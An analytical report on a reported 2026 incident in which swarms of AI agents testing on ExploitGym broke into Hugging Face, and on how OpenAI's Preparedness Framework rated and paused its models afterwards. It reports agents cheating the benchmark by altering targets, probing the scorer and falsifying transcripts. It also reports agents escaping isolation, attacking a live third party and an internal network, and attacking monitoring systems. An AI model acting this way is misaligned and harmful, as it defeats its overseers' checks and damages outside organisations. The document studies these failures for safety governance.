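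The mixture of two models is a smaller complication, because the internal model made up nearly all of the crowd.

Greenblatt and colleagues concluded that the agents together reached milestones that a single long-running agent of similar ability probably couldn't have reached. Their examples come mostly from the agents' efforts to cheat on ExploitGym. Agents built altered versions of the programs they were supposed to attack, set up tripwires that sent back information about the scoring program, and developed ways to falsify parts of their own transcripts.

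Some agents that had little left to gain from their own task ran experiments likely to ruin it, so that the others could learn from the results. One agent acted as a coordinator and handed out hundreds of assignments. The investigators sampled 30 agents at random and found that nine had received work from the coordinator, directly or through other agents. The definition requires that the model be given only a high-level goal. Agents at the end of such a chain followed detailed instructions, but these came from another agent, most likely a copy of the same model, so the model was still doing its own planning.

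The break-in at Hugging Face depended less on the number of agents, at least at first. The agent that had found the exposed credentials also found the first flaw in the company's systems, early on 11 July. Another ran commands on the servers that afternoon, by which time hundreds of others had joined in. OpenAI attributed the main chain of attack to "an instance of this model". If that means a single agent, it is hard to reconcile with the investigators' timeline, or with OpenAI's own account of agents building on one another's discoveries. It seems more likely that a few agents made the crucial discoveries and the others helped them search widely and move fast.

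The hack may also have been luck, since OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym. The agents mainly responsible used an extraordinary amount of reasoning, and a rare success that takes that much reasoning is little evidence of what the model would usually do. But the tests are whether a model "can" do something, with no minimum success rate, and a well-funded attacker could pay for just as many attempts.

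The investigation did not cover the extent of the security breach, and OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report, although the investigators said they knew of no important unexplained redactions. There was far too much material to read, so they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the hack, to analyse most of it. They warned that its summaries might "exaggerate the impressiveness and coordination of agent activities". The broad facts, such as the number of agents and messages, are much more reliable than any judgement about how clever the collective was.

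### Leaked passwords and reduced safeguards

The agents started with leaked user credentials, so they didn't break into Hugging Face purely by skill. A sceptic could say that anyone could have got in with those credentials.

These credentials gave the agents only the rights of ordinary users, including the right to upload files, which anyone can get by opening a free account. The agents apparently couldn't open one. Greenblatt and colleagues saw them trying to create accounts, and OpenAI told the investigators that it had found no successful attempt. So the credentials were a real help, but the agents still needed unknown flaws to get from a user's account to the company's servers, and they stole the more powerful credentials from inside. Human attackers routinely use leaked passwords, and neither test excludes an attack that uses them.

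The leaked credentials weaken the evidence on how hardened the target was. They helped the agents with the first step, and nobody knows whether the agents would have found another way without them.

The framework requires OpenAI to assign a risk level with safeguards off, so the other common objection, that OpenAI had switched them off, does not affect the level. OpenAI wrote that its evaluations should use a version of the model with "a negligible rate of safety-based refusals" and the most capable settings available, to approximate what a determined attacker could get out of the model. Safeguards matter later, when OpenAI judges whether it has reduced the risk enough.

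The framework also treats any single attempt to measure a model's ability as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling", because better methods may later get more out of the same model. If OpenAI applies that rule to the hack, what the agents did in July is the least that the internal research model could do. This slightly strengthens the reply about "many" systems, but it doesn't show that the model could have hacked more than two companies.

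### Whether the hack was a surprise

Epoch AI argued that the hack was roughly what people should have expected. Expert assessments and several independent benchmarks had already suggested that leading models could carry out such an attack with their safeguards disabled. One of these benchmarks, ExploitBench, tests whether a model can build exploits that take control of a web browser. In one case, Anthropic's Mythos produced a more reliable exploit than the best previous human attempt. Many of the examples combined several exploits to gain more and more access, as the agents did at Hugging Face.

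If models that OpenAI rated High could already have carried out the hack, it would seem to belong at High, which can look like an argument against the experts. OpenAI has kept that rating for GPT-5.6 Sol. In August, Help Net Security quoted the company as saying the model "was assessed as High" and below Critical. Because the statement is in the past tense, it is unclear whether OpenAI had reviewed the rating after the hack.

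But Epoch AI was asking whether the hack was foreseeable, and did not place it at either level. Its argument fits equally well with the idea that OpenAI had underrated its models. Epoch AI also found that Mythos and GPT-5.6 Sol were very large leaps above the earlier trend in hacking ability, which counts against the idea that nothing had changed. And it was writing before OpenAI revealed how unequally the two models in the hack had contributed. The August account fits the prediction less well, because GPT-5.6 Sol agents mostly repeated or used what other agents had found.

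The benchmarks also differed from the hack. ExploitGym specifies which flaw the agent should use, and the UK ranges start it with a foothold in a network without defenders. Predicting an attack on a live company from those results took some extrapolation, which turned out to be correct.

### The words that decide it

The experts' claim is stronger under the novel-attack test than under the zero-day test. Johnston's argument about chained zero-days points to the zero-day test, but there the claim depends on counting two companies as "many" critical systems and assuming that the model could find deeper flaws than it did. Calvin's version, which was about the internal model and the Critical criteria in general, holds up better.

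Under the novel-attack test, the outcome depends mostly on the meaning of "hardened" and, to a lesser degree, "novel". OpenAI called the environments that the agents attacked hardened, and it gave new zero-days as an example of novelty. If the terms are read that way, the internal research model met the definition. To deny this, OpenAI would have to say that "hardened" means something tougher in the framework than in its own technical report, or that a new zero-day is not enough to make an operation novel. The contrast with "reasonably hardened" gives some support to the first argument, and OpenAI's remark that agent collectives don't rewrite the rules of intrusion supports the second. But OpenAI wrote the definition and left its terms vague, so it is in a poor position to insist on the strictest reading after the fact.

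Someone could also treat the general description of Critical as an extra condition, so that the model would also have to create a real risk of a new kind of severe harm. The hack caused no such harm, and an attack on a company that hosts datasets doesn't show that the same model could disable a hospital system or a power grid. This is the most serious objection to the claim that the hack meets the definition. Even so, OpenAI described the abilities shown in the hack as "a critical shift in the security landscape", and warned that criminals would soon use groups of agents for more sophisticated attacks.

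## Who decides that a threshold has been crossed

Under the Preparedness Framework, only OpenAI can decide whether the hack fits the definition of Critical. It has publicly classified one model, Astra, as Critical, but has not published a level for the internal research model that did most of the hacking.

### From test scores to a decision

OpenAI starts with "scalable evaluations", automated tests that stand in for a dangerous ability. For each test, it sets in advance an "indicative threshold", a score that would suggest a model has reached High or Critical. OpenAI runs these tests on every model the framework covers before deploying it. Staff compile the results, along with anything that affects how to interpret them, in a Capabilities Report and submit it to the Safety Advisory Group.

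The group can conclude that the model has or hasn't crossed a threshold, or ask for a "deep dive", a slower investigation that might include attacks by human experts or tests by outside organisations. Its decision reflects "holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence" as well as scores, so the group seems free to rate a model higher than its scores suggest, or to discount high scores from a bad test.

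OpenAI was slightly unclear about who makes the final decision on a model's risk level. In one place, the advisory group "determines" that a model has crossed a threshold. In an appendix, all final decisions belong to "OpenAI Leadership", meaning the chief executive, Sam Altman, or someone he designates. Leadership can also decide without the group, which cannot "filibuster". Leadership appoints the group's members for one-year terms and chooses its chair. So Altman or his designee appoints the people who would have to tell him that a model's development must stop, which supports the complaint by Coggins and colleagues about the chief executive's power.

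The board is the main check on that power. Its Safety and Security Committee can review decisions and demand reports, and the board can reverse a decision or order a different course. But the framework doesn't require the committee to review any particular rating.

Nobody outside OpenAI can start an assessment, demand the Capabilities Report or appeal against a rating. The company promises to work with outside testers if it thinks a deployment warrants deeper testing and such testing is "available and feasible", and the advisory group may ask independent experts for opinions.

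Employees can report a suspected violation, which OpenAI promises to investigate. They can also ask for a summary of a model's test results and of the group's recommendation on its level, except where the material is highly sensitive. OpenAI promises to publish its findings only for "major deployments", so it may have rated the internal research model without telling anyone outside the company.

The framework also includes a fast track, which lets the advisory group handle a report urgently when a risk develops quickly. OpenAI gives the example of a change in its understanding of how safe a model is. A model breaking into another company during testing is a clear case for using the fast track.

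It is not certain who does the staff work behind these decisions. The *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI disbanded its preparedness team in July, the month of the hack. According to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026), OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains. The advisory group and the chief executive would keep the same formal roles either way, but the group can judge only the evidence that others gather for it.

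### Whether the rules cover an internal prototype

OpenAI could say that the internal research model never needed a rating, because it was a prototype that only a few people used.

OpenAI wrote its rules on scope mainly with releases in mind. They apply to any new or updated "deployment" that could plausibly reach a threshold, unless OpenAI has already addressed the risks in an earlier safeguards report. The examples include "significant agents deployed only internally" that substantially advance what models can do.

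There is a good case that the internal research model was an advance of that kind, since OpenAI described it in July as more capable than GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI later emphasized that the two models were similar in scale, but scale is a poor measure of what special training had added.

It is harder to say whether OpenAI had "deployed" the model. Testing a model isn't the same as using it for work, and OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, an overview from November 2026, treats research and internal deployment as separate stages. A prototype under evaluation seems to belong to the research stage. But OpenAI's staff also used this model for internal research, which is small-scale deployment.

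A second rule in the framework doesn't depend on the word "deployment". If OpenAI's forecasts suggest that a model could pose a severe risk before release, the company promises to choose a suitable checkpoint (a saved version of the model from some point in its training) and apply the framework to it. The rule's weakness is that OpenAI makes the forecast. OpenAI may honestly have had no such forecast for the internal research model before July, but it could hardly have gone on developing the model without one after the hack.

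A narrow reading of the scope rules would also defeat the purpose of requiring safeguards during development, because that requirement would rarely apply if the framework did not cover models until deployment.

OpenAI has mostly acted as if the framework covers internal use of its models. In its August report, OpenAI described the ExploitGym run as routine testing of the cyber abilities of the internal research model and GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document that accompanied Astra's release, states that, given what Astra can do, the framework requires safeguards "even for internal deployment".

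The framework is best read as covering the internal research model, at least once the hack had shown what the model could do. But where coverage is unclear, the advisory group that rates models also makes the final decision on which ones need a rating.

### What OpenAI has said about the models in the hack

On 28 July, OpenAI promised a review under the framework by its advisory group and board committee, but didn't say what they would review. *Fortune* had asked three days earlier whether the models were at Critical, so it sounds as if OpenAI was promising to decide their risk level. It could also have meant a review of its safeguards, which is part of the advisory group's job too.

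OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (7 August 2026) says that the company had assessed "previous models, including GPT‑5.6‑Sol" at High rather than Critical. GPT-5.6 Sol's rating was already known, but it's less clear whether "previous models" includes the internal research model. If it does, OpenAI had rated that model before finishing its investigation of the model's actions, and possibly before the hack. The phrase more likely refers to models that OpenAI had released. Readers could easily conclude that OpenAI had found every model before Astra to be below Critical, which is more than the company said.

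In its technical report of 26 August, OpenAI explained that the advisory group assesses the capabilities of its most advanced models, judges safeguards and makes recommendations to leadership. It also wrote that its repairs, "along with the investigation more broadly", had gone through its safety governance processes, which may be how it kept its July promise. But OpenAI didn't give a level for the internal research model or report what the advisory group had concluded about it.

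In the post that accompanied the report, OpenAI called the hack a "warning shot" and accepted that current models were capable enough for people to lose control of them. But when it wrote about "cyber-critical capabilities", it meant those that models of Astra's class "may" have.

The missing risk level attracted little attention. Forlini (2026) published a long article, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, on the day the report came out. It pointed out that OpenAI had left out the exact prompt it gave the agents and had published much less technical detail than Hugging Face, but it didn't mention the model's risk level. The outside investigation by METR and Redwood Research was about the agents' behaviour, so it didn't give the level either.

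OpenAI came closest to an answer in September, when it wrote about a different model, Astra. On 1 September, it called Astra "the first model we are designating at this level", which means it had not designated the internal research model. Two days later, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) described Astra as the "first model to reach" Critical in cybersecurity. The second phrase implies that every earlier model fell short, whereas a company can fail to designate a model because it never considered the question. Both phrases come from product announcements that don't mention the internal research model's level, so they are weak evidence that anyone at OpenAI had compared that model with the definition and decided that it didn't fit.

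No later determination is publicly known. OpenAI made the July promise on its page about the incident. As of early September, the newest entry there was a 26 August note directing readers to the company's findings.

OpenAI may have seen no need to publish a rating, because it had already shut the model down and ratings exist mainly to determine which safeguards a model needs. But the public would have learned from a published rating whether the halt clause had applied in July. It would also have shown how OpenAI applies the novel-attack test to a real attack, which will matter for later models. OpenAI could have said in one sentence that the group had considered the model and placed it at High, and why.

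### How OpenAI put Astra at Critical

OpenAI was much quicker and more open about Astra. On 7 August it wrote that it had concluded "last night" that it "cannot rule out" Critical cyber capabilities, after evaluations over the previous few days and assessments by experts. The framework doesn't provide for this verdict. It seems to have meant that OpenAI would investigate further and take precautions in the meantime, including pausing some work on Astra.

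OpenAI made the decision itself. A White House official told Axios that the company had "voluntarily informed the administration" of its plan to delay the release (*OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*). Twenty-five days later, OpenAI designated Astra Critical, and on 3 September it released the model as GPT-6 Astra.

#### The automated tests

Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a browser-exploit test, even at the lowest reasoning effort OpenAI tried, according to the system card. The test contains 41 known flaws in V8, the part of Google Chrome that runs code from websites, and OpenAI gives the model a description of each flaw and its fix.

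OpenAI warned that this score may be too high, because Astra may have learned about some of the flaws during training. In one task, the model failed to exploit the flaw it was given, then succeeded by recalling a different, already published one, which isn't what the test was meant to measure.

To avoid this problem, OpenAI built an internal set of 20 high-severity V8 flaws that became public after Astra's training data ended. Astra took control far more often than GPT-5.6 Sol and needed much less reasoning to do it. It also found and used two zero-days that nobody had asked it to look for. These results are better evidence, but the model still starts the test with information about a flaw, whereas the Critical threshold requires it to find flaws itself.

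Another internal test, Sandbox Bench, more closely resembles what happened in July. It has 22 targets modelled on software in OpenAI's systems, including the kind of program that controls what an isolated computer can reach on the internet. The software's maintainers knew of only one of the flaws. Astra broke 10 of the targets and GPT-5.6 Sol broke one.

OpenAI also reran ExploitGym, using an updated version that keeps agents offline throughout. An AI judge now checks that an agent used the intended flaw, which the agents in July wrongly believed OpenAI was already checking. Astra did better than GPT-5.6 Sol on this test too.

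#### The expert tests

The most important evidence came from tests against a browser and an operating system, both widely used and strongly protected. OpenAI's experts gave Astra a goal, the source code and common research tools. They supervised it for safety and checked its results, but they weren't allowed to offer ideas or steer its research.

Astra took 29 hours to find several unknown flaws in the browser and combine them into an attack that escaped the browser's sandbox. The experts then discovered that the version they had supplied lacked some of the protections in the public release, so they asked Astra to adapt its attack to that release, which it did in another 12 hours. Astra needed less than 12 hours to find new flaws in the operating system and turn an ordinary user's access into full control of the machine.

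The outside tester Irregular, whose results appear in the same document, also found a large improvement. Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges that involved finding and exploiting flaws in real software and hardware, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Its successes included zero-days in browsers, mobile phones and cloud databases. However, Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and Astra solved none of the seven hardest challenges.

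The two sets of results don't necessarily conflict, because Irregular ran its tests without internet access, while OpenAI's experts gave Astra web access and let it run up to 64 helpers at once. Still, OpenAI rated the model Critical even though an outside tester had found a limit to what it could break.

### How OpenAI reads its own threshold

OpenAI quoted both alternative tests for Critical when it designated Astra, but didn't say which one Astra had met. The evidence points to the zero-day test, because OpenAI's experts asked Astra to break particular products in a laboratory, and none of the published results involves an attack on a working organisation.

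The table compares the hack with those expert tests.

| | Internal research model in July | Astra in the expert tests |
|---|---|---|
| Target | A package service inside OpenAI, then Hugging Face's live systems | A browser and an operating system in a laboratory |
| Who chose the target | The agents | OpenAI's staff |
| People defending the target | Hugging Face's security team | Nobody |
| Copies working together | About 1,200 agents, some 95% of them running on this model | One main agent with up to 64 helpers |
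| Most serious result | Administrator-level access across several groups of servers | An escape from the browser's sandbox, and full control of the operating system |
| Leaked passwords | Agents used them to get started | No part in the published account |
| Level that OpenAI has published | None | Critical |

Some objections to the experts' claim look weaker after Astra's designation. One was that "hardened" might mean nearly impregnable. OpenAI evidently doesn't think so, since Irregular's finding about fully hardened targets didn't prevent the designation. Hugging Face may still not have been hardened enough, because a current browser is probably a tougher target than the servers the agents took over. But the designation puts the threshold below the iPhone example in the 2023 beta, or at least makes that example a poor guide to what OpenAI requires now.

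Another objection was that many agents carried out the hack, while the definition refers to a single model. But OpenAI gave Astra 64 helpers to share its work and credited the result to Astra. The hack involved more than a thousand agents that found one another by accident, so the two cases differ in number and organisation, but OpenAI has not suggested that either affects a model's level.

"Without human intervention" also allows considerable human help. People chose Astra's targets, supplied the source code and made a second request when the first version of the browser proved too easy, yet OpenAI considered the work fully autonomous. By that standard, restarting ExploitGym in July didn't count as intervention in the hack.

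The previous section's most serious objection was that a Critical model might also have to create a real risk of a new kind of severe harm. OpenAI based Astra's designation on the threshold wording and on Astra's test results. In the system card, it also considered catastrophes, such as a self-spreading attack through widely used software, the disruption of industrial systems, and a break-in at international financial systems that costs billions, but it used these scenarios to decide what safeguards Astra needed. It published no demonstration that Astra could cause any of the three. If OpenAI didn't require such a demonstration from Astra, it would be odd to require one from the internal research model.

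Two parts of the definition, severity and breadth, still weaken the experts' case. Astra used new flaws to take full control of an operating system, the kind of result Johnston thought might be missing from the July hack. Severity may therefore matter more to OpenAI than its plain-language summary of the threshold suggested. Astra also succeeded against a wider range of software, counting Irregular's results and Sandbox Bench. OpenAI still had to generalise from a limited sample to "many" systems, but the sample was larger than two companies.

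So Astra's designation doesn't show that the internal research model would have passed the zero-day test. It also provides almost no information about the novel-attack test, because OpenAI didn't need to apply it. That is unfortunate, since the experts' claim is strongest on that test.

The cybersecurity part of the document contains many scores but no cut-off at which a model becomes Critical. OpenAI wrote only that "based on our evaluations" it believed Astra met the threshold. For biology, OpenAI did publish cut-offs. One test asks a model to predict how changes to a human protein affect what the protein does. OpenAI set a provisional cut-off of 0.60 for this test after internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts, and Astra scored 0.40.

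Such a judgement may well be right, and the framework allows it. But it means outsiders cannot tell whether the internal research model would have crossed the threshold. The threshold falls somewhere between GPT-5.6 Sol's 34 challenges and Astra's 86 on Irregular's test. The internal research model was more capable than GPT-5.6 Sol, but it could fall on either side.

### Whether an attack should count for less than a test

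OpenAI publicly raised the possibility of Critical risk within days of Astra's test results. After another of its models carried out a real attack, the company published no comparable statement in more than four months. OpenAI could argue that a test is better evidence than an incident.

For the zero-day test, that is largely true. Experts can choose a range of targets, check how well protected each one is, and confirm that nobody helped. They can also repeat a success to see whether it was luck. The hack can't show how many other systems the agents could have broken into.

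For the novel-attack test, a real attack is better evidence than a laboratory evaluation, which can only imitate a whole operation against a live organisation. Test designers choose a target they believe a model might be able to break. They usually leave out the defenders, and they may supply source code that a real attacker wouldn't have. OpenAI itself used the hack as evidence in July, when it wrote that simulated attacks had shown "theoretical capabilities" and that the incident implied these "do apply in real-world settings". It also wrote in the same post that advanced models can find and exploit "novel attack paths in real-world systems" without access to source code, which is close to the definition of Critical.

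OpenAI's procedure does not give test scores priority over evidence from a real attack. A deep dive can include any activity that the advisory group requests, and the July attack was something like a deep dive, though OpenAI had not requested it. OpenAI also had a reason not to rely on scores in this case, because the agents gained nothing on ExploitGym by breaking into Hugging Face. A Capabilities Report that listed only scores would have looked the same without the break-in.

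A better argument for caution is that bad conduct shouldn't by itself raise a model's risk level, because the levels don't measure conduct. Much of what alarmed people about the hack was how the agents behaved. OpenAI later built a test from the hardest ExploitGym tasks, with security systems nearby that a model could attack. According to OpenAI, GPT-5.6 Sol without its usual safeguards tried to attack them in 56% of runs, and Astra never did. Astra is nonetheless at Critical, while GPT-5.6 Sol is at High, a lower level.

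The attack still matters because it shows what the agents were able to do. The behaviors that OpenAI decided Astra's safeguards must prevent include a model "acting against a live third-party target" without permission, in internal development as well as in released products. The Hugging Face hack is a clear example of this behavior.

The intrusion into OpenAI's own systems on 19 July raises the same problem. Agents running on a separate internal model from Astra's family found keys that earlier agents had left behind and used them to regain administrator access. From there they took control of a group of servers and may have exposed a small part of OpenAI's internal infrastructure to the internet, according to OpenAI's technical report.

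This model's later-stage training differed from Astra's, so the episode is little evidence of what Astra would be inclined to do. It is better evidence of Astra's ability, since models in one family usually have a lot in common. These agents started with keys left over from somebody else's success, so the episode is weaker evidence of skill than the attack on Hugging Face. Still, by 20 July OpenAI had evidence from its own servers of what a close relative of Astra could do. When it told the public on 7 August that Astra might be Critical, it cited tests from the previous few days and said Astra had not been involved in exploiting Hugging Face. It didn't disclose the related model's part in the July intrusion until 26 August.

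## What the promise to halt required and what OpenAI stopped

Between July and October 2026, OpenAI shut down its internal research model, held back several training runs and, for about a week, suspended most work with its most capable models. It is hard to say whether this amounted to the halt it had promised, because the promise is an eighteen-word instruction in a table, and OpenAI's duties under it vary greatly depending on how it is read.

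### How to read the halt clause

The halt clause applies when a model reaches the Critical level, but OpenAI didn't specify whether that happens when the model gains the ability or when the Safety Advisory Group decides that it has.

The rest of the framework gives some support for waiting until the group has decided. OpenAI set milder duties for models that it only expects to reach Critical, which would have little point if suspicion alone required a halt.

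On the other hand, a model is equally dangerous before and after the group meets. OpenAI took 25 days to go from saying it couldn't rule out Critical for Astra to saying Astra was Critical. If a halt begins only with the formal finding, a company can delay the finding until its safeguards are ready. OpenAI took a more cautious approach to doubt elsewhere in the framework. If a model may be deliberately underperforming in a test, one of the two options is to "use a conservative upper bound" on its results.

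As written, the halt clause doesn't apply to a model that "may be Critical." The distinction matters less in practice, because a model that OpenAI expects to reach Critical must have extra safeguards during development, and OpenAI must stop any work for which it can't yet provide them.

The clause also doesn't specify what OpenAI must stop developing. It probably means the model that reached Critical, which is how OpenAI illustrated the rule in the 2023 beta. Version 2 also offers some support for this reading, since the advisory group is to recommend actions that are "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible" while still reducing the risk.

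But stopping one model would achieve little if OpenAI could keep training its successor, which would probably be at least as capable. The halt is needed because OpenAI hasn't worked out how to handle such a model safely, and that applies equally to the next one. Taken to its limit, this argument would stop all frontier training, including research on the safeguards that OpenAI needs to specify. The text and its purpose best fit a reading between these two, in which the halt covers the model at Critical, any model derived from it, and any other that OpenAI expects to reach that level.

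A halt ends once OpenAI has specified the standards, although the separate rule on safeguards during development still applies afterward. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison of AI companies' policies, describes such commitments as promises to halt if dangerous capabilities emerge before the right protections "can be put in place". This fairly summarizes OpenAI's two rules together, but the halt clause alone requires OpenAI only to specify the standards.

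The table shows what the narrowest and broadest readings would have required.

| | Narrow reading | Broad reading |
|---|---|---|
| What starts a halt | A formal finding that a model is at Critical | Good evidence that a model may be at Critical |
| What OpenAI must stop | Development of that model | All frontier development |
| When work may resume | Once OpenAI has written the standards | Once the safeguards are in place and OpenAI has checked that they work |
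| Duty after the July hack | No halt, unless OpenAI privately found a model to be at Critical | Stop all frontier development as soon as the evidence was in |
| Duty after the 7 August announcement about Astra | Extra safeguards, but no halt before a formal finding | Stop all frontier development until the safeguards were ready |

### The shutdown of the internal research model

On 20 July, when OpenAI found evidence linking its agents to the Hugging Face attack, it stopped the ExploitGym runs and blocked any new ones. By 23 July, staff had reported that all work involving the internal research model's family was shut down, and OpenAI had restricted access to the model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. On 25 July, it stopped all training and inference (running a trained model) related to the internal research model and models derived from it.

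These dates don't quite fit together, because if all work with the family had ended by 23 July, nothing should have been left to stop two days later. OpenAI's phrase for the earlier date is "reported shut down", so the reports may have been incomplete. On 29 July, a day after telling the public that the model was deactivated, the company found and shut down another version from the same family, which had been getting little use.

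*Fortune* published the experts' remarks on 25 July too, but there is no public evidence that the article led to the shutdown, which had been under way for days.

For this model, OpenAI did roughly what a strict halt would require. It stopped the model and its derivatives within days of learning what the agents had done, then moved the remaining copies into restricted storage. But it presented these steps as part of its response to a security incident, and accordingly it can re-enable models for one piece of work at a time, subject to review, monitoring and limits on network access. Under the halt clause, it would first have to specify what safeguards are sufficient for Critical risk.

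GPT-5.6 Sol stayed on sale. In its August report, OpenAI described GPT-5.6 as commercially available and said the hack had not affected the availability of its products. The framework allows OpenAI to sell GPT-5.6 Sol if it belongs at High and has adequate safeguards.

### The pauses in training

OpenAI's other pauses affected models it was still building or testing. Several involved reinforcement learning (RL), a stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens the behavior that earns high scores. OpenAI considered RL runs with its most advanced models among its riskiest work because the models may have access to tools, sensitive systems and networks.

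The table lists the main pauses that OpenAI has described.

| Work | When OpenAI stopped it | When it resumed |
|---|---|---|
| Internal research model and its derivatives | In stages, by 29 July | No announced restart |
| Research runs in which frontier models could execute code or use tools that could reach the internet | Immediately after the hack came to light | Case by case, under tighter controls |
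| RL training on the latest models meant for release | After the hack, for two weeks | By 18 August, on a smaller scale |
| Astra work below the new security standard | 7 August | As each piece of work met the standard |
| The largest planned RL run | Before 18 August | 28 August |
| Some smaller experimental training runs | Before 1 September | Still on hold on 1 September |
| Training, evaluation and tool use with the most capable models | Late September | 1 October |

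OpenAI disclosed the two-week pause on 18 August, after it had ended, and did not give exact dates. It later said the pause had applied to some of Astra's training. OpenAI did not mention in either account stopping pretraining, the earlier stage in which a model learns from large amounts of text.

Michael Dalton, a member of OpenAI's technical staff, had already said at the Black Hat security conference in early August that the company was "consciously slowing down research to enhance security", Axios reported.

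On 7 August, when OpenAI announced that Astra might be at "Critical" risk, it paused only the activities that fell short of its new security requirements. As of 18 August, a "significant number" of Astra workloads were still on hold, and OpenAI was moving safety and alignment research to the new environments first.

OpenAI said the largest RL run was for future versions of Astra, so pausing it didn't necessarily delay Astra itself. OpenAI restarted the run on 28 August, four days before it publicly designated Astra as Critical.

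#### When Astra became Critical

Some of the press was more definite than OpenAI on this point. In *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*, Forlini (2026) reported on 18 August that OpenAI had determined that Astra presented a "Critical" risk. OpenAI's post that day cited only "preliminary evidence" that Astra "may" meet the threshold. OpenAI removed the "may" two weeks later. Forlini's wording may reflect a briefing at which OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, discussed Astra with reporters, since she paraphrased him as treating the threshold as already met. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* kept the qualification.

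Forlini pointed out that OpenAI had committed to pausing development once a model reached Critical. If OpenAI had concluded by 18 August that Astra was at Critical, even a narrow reading of the halt clause required it to stop developing Astra until it had specified the standards. If Astra only might be at Critical, OpenAI had to apply extra safeguards, which is what it did.

#### Whether OpenAI had specified a standard

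By 18 August, OpenAI had "defined and started implementing" stronger requirements for research with its frontier models, including stronger isolation for any work that runs code written by a model, network barriers that should hold even if one part fails, and constant testing against simulated attacks. On 1 September, the company added that safeguards for a model as capable as Astra had to stop malicious users from developing exploits for unknown flaws in well-protected critical systems or carrying out whole attacks. The safeguards also had to detect and contain harmful actions that the model took without permission.

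This is probably enough to count as specifying standards, since the halt clause doesn't require OpenAI to publish them. But neither post mentions the clause or presents the requirements as the standards it calls for. The published descriptions are also too general for an outsider to check whether a particular training run met the requirements.

#### How the record compares with each reading

On the narrow reading, OpenAI never had to halt Astra. It designated Astra as Critical and announced that the safeguards were good enough for release in the same post, so there was no period in which the clause required a halt. Both conclusions may have been the honest result of several weeks' work, but if the clause depends on a formal finding, it requires very little.

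OpenAI did not stop enough in the summer to satisfy the broad reading of its promise. It continued smaller training runs and some work on Astra and on products for customers.

OpenAI's record is more mixed under the middle reading. From 7 August, it allowed only Astra work that met its new requirements, which comes close to satisfying that reading. Its conduct from 20 July to 7 August is harder to defend. It was still working out the requirements, although the two-week pause probably covered much of that time. OpenAI hadn't yet seen the August test results, but it already had a reason to expect that Astra might reach Critical, because a model from Astra's family had taken control of some of its own servers on 19 July.

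### Arguments over a partial pause

Jeffrey Ladish of Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies dangerous AI capabilities, thought the pause should have followed the hack. OpenAI's later account of the two-week pause showed that part of it did. His complaint applies better to the restrictions on Astra, which OpenAI announced more than two weeks after it had linked its models to the attack.

OpenAI told reporters on 18 August that the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", though it said the incident had shown how urgent they were. But in a post published that day, it listed the hack first among the developments behind the changes, and in a post on 1 September it said it had paused training after the incident to strengthen its systems. The safeguards may have had several causes, but the two-week pause was at least partly a response to the hack.

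The best defence of a partial pause is that OpenAI needs to run its models to find out whether its safeguards work. While the largest run was on hold, the company used smaller training runs and evaluations to study how models behaved and to test its safeguards. A complete stop would have prevented that research too, and the halt clause states no exception for safety work. But OpenAI decided which work was safe enough to continue using requirements it was still developing, which weakens this defence.

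OpenAI wrote that the security work had caused "great cost and delays" to its research, and estimated that the new monitoring used about 20% as much computing power as the activity being monitored. Forlini said the two-week pause was the first time OpenAI had paused parts of its development over safety concerns.

Axios was less impressed. Its *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) noted that OpenAI and Anthropic were both slowing some releases, "but neither is stopping", and called "pacing", the industry's preferred word, the blander term. Nine days earlier, *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) had asked whether AI companies would really slow down or their financial ambitions would win.

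Anthropic, by contrast, told Axios that its own guardrails prevented the misbehaviour that might call for a pause like OpenAI's. That claim is hard to accept at face value, because Anthropic had already found evidence that its models had also broken into real systems during testing.

The timing supports Zvi's older argument that a pause must begin before a model reaches Critical. OpenAI released Astra less than four weeks after first announcing that it might be at Critical. Most of Astra's development was presumably complete by the time of that announcement, so a halt then would mainly have affected its testing, release and successors.

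### The September pause and GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI's broadest pause came after Astra's release. On 20 September, an agent in a training run that was supposed to see only a stored copy of the web found a gap in the company's network filtering, reached the public internet and used a chatbot there. OpenAI stopped that run, then decided to pause all other training, evaluation and tool use with its most capable models, according to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026).

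EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026) dates the pause from 20 September to 1 October. The full pause seems to have been shorter, because Condon (2026) reported in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* that OpenAI decided to pause hours after a disclosure on Friday 25 September about agents that had exceeded their instructions on federal websites. Those incidents happened in the summer, and OpenAI attributed the pause to the gap in its network controls in its own report.

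Condon counted this as the second time in three months that OpenAI had "halted development of its models". That description fits September better than July, when the company stopped only some of its training. In September it stopped nearly everything a frontier model might do with tools, and it promised to resume only after confirming the repair and attacking the system again to look for other weaknesses. Those conditions are close to the broad reading, under which safeguards must work before development continues.

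But OpenAI paused in September because a control had failed, not because a model had reached a new level. OpenAI explained that in its safety case, its written argument that the training was safe, it had assumed that the model couldn't reach the live internet. Because Astra was already at Critical, the framework required OpenAI to have adequate safeguards while developing it further, and the company had just learned that one of them didn't work. So the pause is better seen as applying the rule on safeguards than the halt clause, whether or not OpenAI saw it that way. The company said it expected to "hit pause" again as AI develops.

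OpenAI later had its strongest models attack the rebuilt training environment. *Securing our frontier model training environment*, which OpenAI published on 23 October, lists escapes from hardened virtual machines and new paths to the internet among the findings. This suggests that a written standard for isolation is a poor stopping point by itself, since OpenAI kept finding ways around its barriers after strengthening them.

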